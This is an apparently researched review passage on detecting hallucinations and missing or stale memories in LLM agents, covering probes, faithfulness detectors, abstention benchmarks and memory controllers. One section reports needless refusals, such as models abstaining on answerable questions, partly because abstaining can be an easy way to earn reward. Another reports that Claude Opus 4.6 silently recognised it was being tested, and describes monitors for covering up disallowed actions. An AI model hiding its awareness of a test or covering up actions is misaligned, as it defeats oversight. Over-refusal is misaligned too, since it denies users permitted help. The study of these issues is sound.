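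Truthfulness probes predict directly whether a statement is true, without estimating entropy. The best known, SAPLMA (2023), is trained on the model's internal activity on statements labelled true or false. It is unclear whether such probes detect truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which adding negation to the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

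The method introduced in *ReDeEP* (2024) has a narrower aim, which is to detect answers that are unfaithful to the retrieved text. It compares two influences on each token $t$ of the answer:

$$\mathcal{H}(t) = \alpha \sum_{l} P_l(t) - \beta \sum_{h} E_h(t)$$

$P_l$ measures how much the feed-forward block in layer $l$ changes the model's prediction, which *ReDeEP* treats as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training. $E_h$ measures how much the copying attention head $h$ draws on the retrieved text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. An answer's score is the average over its tokens, and a high score suggests that the model relied on its training when it should have used the text. *SEReDeEP* (2025) combines this approach with semantic entropy.

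Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, take a different approach to the same task. Their detector, RAGLens, uses a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that breaks the activity at one layer into features. For each feature, it records the highest activation anywhere in the answer, because a long answer may contain only one invented number. It keeps the features that reveal most about whether people labelled an answer as hallucinated, and adds up their contributions:

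$$g(\Pr(\text{unfaithful})) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(\bar{z}_j)$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the highest activation of feature $j$, $f_j$ is a curve learned from the labelled answers, and $g$ converts a probability into a scale on which contributions can be added. Because the score is a sum, a developer can see which features raised it and which words in the answer activated them.

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on answers from two older models, Llama-2 7B and 13B. The answers came from RAGTruth and Dolly, two collections in which people had marked the hallucinations. The table shows AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

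| Method | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| RAGLens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

### A rule that does nearly as well

Some of these scores may have little to do with hallucination. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarising, and writing text from structured data such as a business listing. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that people found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2 7B's texts written from structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. They tested a rule that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else, without checking the content. Its AUC was 0.71, about the same as the semantic entropy probe and SAPLMA and only slightly below ReDeEP.

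When tested on one task at a time with the same model, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for structured data. An AUC below 0.5 means that it tended to rate good texts as more suspicious than bad ones. Question answering is the closest of the three to using agent memory, and an AUC of 0.64 is too low for an alarm that a user could rely on.

Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth also did badly on unfamiliar data. Their overall AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. With Llama-3 8B, ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.62 on Dolly when tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 with the settings chosen for RAGTruth. A developer using one of these detectors would therefore need labelled failures from their own agent to tune it, and silent failures are the hardest to label.

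This study, which came out before RAGLens, included a simpler classifier based on sparse features. That classifier scored 0.48 on SQuAD, so sparse features don't guarantee that a detector will generalise. RAGLens scores 0.13 above the simple rule on RAGTruth with the 7B model, a difference the rule can't explain. However, the main comparison by Xiong and colleagues gives a single RAGTruth score for all three tasks, so the task type could still account for part of the result.

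Later papers found further problems with ReDeEP. It must store the full record of which tokens attend to which, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on long texts, some responses exceeded the available memory and received a default score of 0.5. This matters less for mem0, which retrieves five short entries, than for an agent with a long conversation in its prompt. *FACTUM* (2026) criticises ReDeEP's two measures as imprecise, at least for detecting false citations.

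Access is a bigger obstacle for most developers, since many agents run on commercial models that don't expose their internal activity. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that a probe trained on the activity of the model that wrote an answer works only for that model, so this method can't be used with closed models. It instead has a separate, open model read the answer and examines that model's activity. RAGLens can work this way too. This approach can check whether an answer matches the retrieved text, but it can't show what happened inside the closed model.

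### Faithful answers to false memories

Even a perfect faithfulness detector would miss many memory failures, because Xiong and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the text the model was given. After the bad update about the nephew, for example, the store might contain the entry "User has outgrown his peanut allergy." If the agent retrieves this entry and recommends satay, the answer is consistent with the entry, so ReDeEP and RAGLens shouldn't flag it. The agent would probably give a similar answer each time, so semantic entropy would stay low. A truthfulness probe wouldn't help either, because the model learned nothing in training about whether this user can eat peanuts.

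The table shows what the signals should do if they worked perfectly. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not test results.

| What happened | Semantic entropy | Faithfulness detector |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is false and the model follows it | No alarm | No alarm |
| The fact is missing and the model invents a different one each time | Alarm | Alarm |
| The fact is missing and the model makes the same guess each time | No alarm | Alarm if it states the guess as fact |
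| The right entry is in the prompt and the model contradicts it | Alarm only if answers vary | Alarm |
| The entry is false and the model ignores it and answers correctly | No alarm | False alarm |

The bottom row could cause problems in practice. If a memory store wrongly records that the capital of France is Lyon and the agent answers "Paris", a faithfulness detector would probably flag the correct answer. A developer who responded by making the agent follow its memory more closely would make it worse.

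These detectors are best suited to use failures, which affected at most 8% of questions in the LoCoMo comparison of storage and search methods. They could also catch some guesses about missing facts, but may miss guesses that the agent doesn't state. For example, an agent that puts satay on a menu may be guessing that the user has no allergies. If it retrieved only recipes, including one for satay, the menu is consistent with every retrieved entry.

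### Anthropic's internal monitors

Anthropic has moved furthest toward using internal signals in deployed models. Its interpretability team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, rather than on fully explaining how models work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more problems.

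Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training favours informative descriptions because they allow better reconstructions, but it doesn't directly reward accuracy. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

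Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also meant to catch unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, rather than to diagnose memory failures. A monitor that translates internal activity might help when an agent notices that a file or a memory is missing but doesn't mention it in its reply. With the false allergy entry, though, even a perfect translation would show only that the model was treating the user as someone who can eat peanuts. Somebody would still have to compare the entry with what the user said in March to discover the mistake.

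## Can an agent tell that a memory is missing or out of date?

An agent could check its own memory before it answers by making three separate judgments: whether the store holds anything relevant to the question (coverage), whether it holds anything the agent must not use, such as a plan the user has since cancelled, and whether the entries the search returned are enough to answer (sufficiency). An agent can get the first two right and still fail on the third, for example when the user's allergy is in the store and up to date but the search returns five recipes instead.

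Psychologists call knowledge of one's own memory metamemory. It is part of metacognition, which the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides into monitoring, or judging one's own cognitive state, and control, or acting on that judgment. One form of monitoring is the feeling of knowing, as when someone can't recall a name but is sure they know it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes evidence that people with a stronger feeling of knowing search their memory longer before giving up. The feeling can be wrong, because a familiar cue can produce it even when the search is making no progress.

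An agent can fail at either part. It may not notice that a memory is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway.

### One question, three versions of a store

In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether models can judge a store before retrieving anything from it. The model sees the question and a short summary of the store. The summary shows how many entries are active, superseded (replaced by a newer fact), retracted or expired. It also lists attribute names, such as "trip_plan", without their values.

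The researchers put each of 148 questions to three versions of a store that differed in one attribute, which gave 444 items. One question was "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?" These are the parts of the summary that changed:

| | Trip is on | Trip is cancelled | No trip recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the category | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Active entries | 55 | 55 | 54 |
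| Retracted entries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "trip_plan" among the names | Yes | Yes | No |

The model had to estimate the probability that the store held outdated content about the question's subject. This estimate should be high only for the middle version. The question is the same for every version, so the model can't infer the answer from its wording.

The score is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for hallucination detectors. It is the chance that an item with outdated content gets a higher estimate than one without. Ties count as half, and guessing scores 0.5. Mullick and Tüzün also calculated a matched score, which compares only the "cancelled" and "on" versions of the same question and counts ties the same way.

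They compared five models with a name lookup, a program that scores each question by its highest similarity to any name on the list of superseded attributes. The default summary lists only superseded attributes by name and just counts retracted and expired entries, so the lookup gives all three Carnival versions the same score.

| Reader | AUROC, default summary | Matched score, default summary | Matched score, all states named |
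|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | 0.88 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | 0.86 | not run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

On the 88 questions about superseded facts, the lookup had a matched score of 0.97, and no model reliably beat it. The three stronger models did better overall because they also used the counts. When the researchers moved the extra count to a different version of the store, their matched scores fell by 0.28 to 0.33. Using the counts may be less helpful in practice, because a real agent sees only one version of its store, and a count of one retracted entry doesn't show whether the user cancelled the Carnival trip or a different one.

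The lists of superseded names averaged only 2.6 names. When the researchers padded them to 60 names, the lookup's AUROC on superseded facts fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07, which put them clearly ahead of the lookup, while the other three models fell along with it. Some of that lead may come from a flaw in the test, since the version with the outdated fact always had a slightly longer list. When the lists were the same length, Sol still led by 0.09, but Luna led on only one of the two measures.

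All these summaries came from a correct record of what had changed. The researchers also tried summaries based on what a real store had written. They used FR-Bank, a store from their own earlier work, and a larger set of 661 questions:

| Reader | Summary from the correct record | Summary from FR-Bank's own records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Name lookup | 0.75 | 0.59 |

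FR-Bank marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as stale, when only about 102 should have been. It also left an outdated statement active after 72% of the changes that replaced a fact. The tested version of mem0, which predates the add-only design, overwrote old entries and exposed only the time of the update. A better model can't make up for this, because the information isn't available to it.

The study covers monitoring and leaves control to later work, but it shows that a good summary could help an agent fetch the right entries. An ordinary search returned 52% of the 104 outdated or cancelled records that mattered. Adding inactive entries whose attribute names matched the question raised this to 82%, whether a model or the name lookup decided when to fetch them. Keeping only the newest entry for each attribute found none of the 26 retracted records. Finding the record may not be enough, because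 in 35 of 89 cases the retrieved entries also included an unmarked copy of the outdated value. On the STALE benchmark, models often recognised a change when asked about it but then accepted a question that assumed the old fact.

### Are the retrieved entries enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the third judgment in systems that answer from retrieved documents. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A model can judge sufficiency without being given the correct answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

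Models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate because the text contained some of the answers, but the models also gave many wrong answers when it didn't. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, mostly from what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the model's confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient to decide when the model should answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points.

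The definition fits some memory failures poorly. By design, context can be sufficient when the answer it contains is wrong, so an entry stating that the user has outgrown a peanut allergy would be sufficient for a question about peanuts even if the user is still allergic. If the context for "What should I cook on Friday?" contains five recipes but not the allergy, a sufficiency check would probably pass it, because the recipes support a plausible answer and the question doesn't mention allergies.

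*Keep It InMind* (2026) measured how often memory systems fail on this kind of indirect question. Most of the systems it tested answered almost perfectly when asked directly for a stored fact, and A-MEM made no errors. When a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the answering model in at most 12% of runs. One system recalled a user's tree-nut allergy on request and then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A correct answer to "What am I allergic to?" therefore doesn't show that an agent will take the allergy into account when it recommends food.

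### Noticing a gap and admitting it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested control more directly. It gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary details, such as the dog's weight in a question about a drug dose. Others rested on a false premise or were about events after the model's training.

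Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the unanswerable questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often it abstained. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so they seem to have detected uncertainty without acting on it. But some of this doubt was indiscriminate, because one of the models had been trained to write "Wait" and question itself. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

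*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had some internal signal that a problem was unsolvable, but their answers didn't mention it. The weakness has persisted in smaller open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and found that training for reasoning made them worse at abstaining relative to answering.

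Newer commercial models vary widely in how often they abstain, but a model that abstains often may be cautious about everything rather than good at detecting gaps. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for OpenAI's Astra. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the largest increases were about 11 points, for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

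An agent with accurate memory can still give wrong answers confidently. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared several memory designs on invented life histories. The most accurate design, Spencer's own, abstained only 8 times in 972 answers, and 93.9% of its errors were specific, confident falsehoods, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate design. The most accurate design made fewer errors overall, but users would have had less warning when it was wrong.

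The information left in memory can also affect whether a model abstains. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models problems such as finding the total price of 7 notebooks at \$4 each and 9 pens at \$2 each, along with a false subtotal for the pens. The models arrived at \$55 instead of the correct \$46. In a new session, Kwon told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong and supplied either an empty memory or a note containing only the \$55 total. The model could not recalculate the total from either. With an empty memory, Grok 4.3 abstained every time. With the note, it gave a wrong answer in 57% of 96 runs. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both cases.

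That caution disappeared when Kwon required the answer as a number in a fixed field, as many software tools do. The same four models then repeated the old total in 72% to 100% of runs. With an empty memory, they never gave that number, though they often made up another. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the agent leave the field blank. The agent also has to stop before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of agents' actions, doesn't count a warning given afterward as abstention.

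### Controlling what enters memory and what leaves it

A separate program can make some of these decisions. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) used one when memories were being stored. They ran a Meta system, which builds a user's memory from existing content, on 100 invented people. An LLM judge found that the source supported 77.9% of the extracted claims about values and beliefs, compared with 96.2% of all others. The model might, for example, record that someone values protecting nature when the source shows only that they enjoy hiking.

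The extractor already gives each claim a confidence score, so the researchers compared three rules for deciding what to store:

| Rule | Claims stored | Stored claims without support | Important source facts covered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 7.8% | 85.3% |
| One confidence threshold for all claims | 81.8% | 6.2% | 70.3% |
| A threshold for values only | 80.3% | 4.0% | 83.3% |

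The third rule is clearly better than the second, but it must have rejected about nine in ten claims about values, since these made up 21.5% of all claims and the rule discarded 19.7% of all claims, every one of them about values. Most of the claims it rejected were supported. Storing no claims about values would have left 3.8% of the stored claims unsupported, so the confidence score added little at this setting. The support rates also depend on the judge. On the same sample of claims about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 84% as supported and GPT-5 rated 62% as supported.

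*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores past bug fixes and has a controller between search and the model. Two bugs can produce almost the same error message but need different repairs. For instance, a locked database may require closing a connection, while an outdated one requires an update. The controller uses 16 features to decide whether to insert a stored fix into the prompt, insert nothing, or ask for feedback. These features include how close the top two matches are and whether the commands and file paths fit.

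The controller learns from rewards that penalise a wrong insertion by 4 points. A stored fix earns 2 points if it is verified and 1 if it is accepted, and correctly holding back earns 0.5. Suppose a fix has probability $p$ of being right and earning both rewards, and is otherwise simply wrong. Ignoring small costs for time and tokens, inserting it pays only if

$$3p - 4(1-p) > 0.5(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.6$$

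In a test that replayed 80 events, the full controller inserted no wrong memories and made as much verified use of stored fixes as a system that always inserted one. Without the options to hold back, its rate of wrong insertions was 17.5%. But in another test, the full controller refused to use memory in all 56 cases, and 42.9% of those refusals were wrong. A program that never used memory would have scored the same. None of these tests used an LLM, and the labels came from a small set of prepared cases, so the results don't show how many bugs a real agent would fix.

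### The cost of needless refusals

An agent that abstains too often loses the benefit of its memory. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions even though the evidence was sufficient, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that training can cause this, because abstaining can be an easier way to earn a reward than answering correctly from messy evidence. To counter this, it adds irrelevant text to answerable examples so that the model learns to answer despite the clutter.

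In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the tradeoff. Their agents searched Wikipedia, and the memories were lessons from earlier questions. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the KUQ and UAQFact datasets. ExpeL is one of the four memory methods they tested.

| Guidance | KUQ: unanswerable questions handled well | KUQ: answerable questions correct | UAQFact: unanswerable questions handled well | UAQFact: answerable questions correct |
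|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Written advice on when to refuse | 60.7% | 44.7% | 87.0% | 51.2% |
| The advice plus ExpeL memories | 87.5% | 38.0% | 94.8% | 46.2% |

The advice helps overall only when enough questions are unanswerable. If a good refusal counts as much as a correct answer, that share must be more than about 13% on KUQ and about 38% on UAQFact. Half the questions in each test set are unanswerable, which is probably a much higher share than a personal assistant would face.

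Asking needlessly and failing to ask rarely do equal harm. If the agent asks about allergies unnecessarily, the user loses a few seconds, but if it doesn't ask and suggests satay, a guest with a peanut allergy could end up in hospital. An agent that used the same threshold for every question would be too cautious about film recommendations or not cautious enough about food.

### Facts that left no trace

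Even an ideal check has a limit, because an allergy that extraction missed can leave the same store as one the user never mentioned. Call the two histories $H_1$ and $H_2$, with $S(H_1) = S(H_2)$. For any question $Q$ and any check $d$ that reads only the question and the store,

$$d(Q, S(H_1)) = d(Q, S(H_2))$$

If a case with a missing memory and a case without one give a check the same input, the check will raise an alarm equally often in both. Its AUROC on such pairs is therefore exactly 0.5, however good the model. The same holds when an update erases a fact without leaving any sign of the change.

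An agent may be able to detect a missing memory if the loss leaves some trace. For example, an entry about asking a restaurant to leave out the peanuts would give the agent a reason to suspect an allergy. The store can also record its own losses. Kwon found that a note cut short to save space led to silent errors unless it included a line about whether it was complete. Similarly, a controller that rejects a claim about the user's values could log the rejection, since the claim would otherwise leave no trace.

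To detect the other losses, an agent needs a record that didn't pass through the faulty step, such as the original conversation. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice-based memory assistant, stores each summary alongside its source text. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that question-answering accuracy was 10.9 points higher with a store of verbatim text than with one of extracted entries. It attributes the difference to what extraction discards, not to the model doing the extracting.

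A program can check the memory store against the original conversation if that conversation is still available. *Memory Tax* (2026) traced sampled facts from the original text to the entries built from them and graded how much information had been lost. A developer could run a similar check soon after each conversation, before the agent relies on the new entries to answer a question. The check could still repeat the mistake made when the entries were written, particularly if it used the same model and prompt.

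The user is also an independent source that the agent can check its memory against. If the allergies field in the memory store is empty, the agent can ask the user about allergies before it plans the menu.
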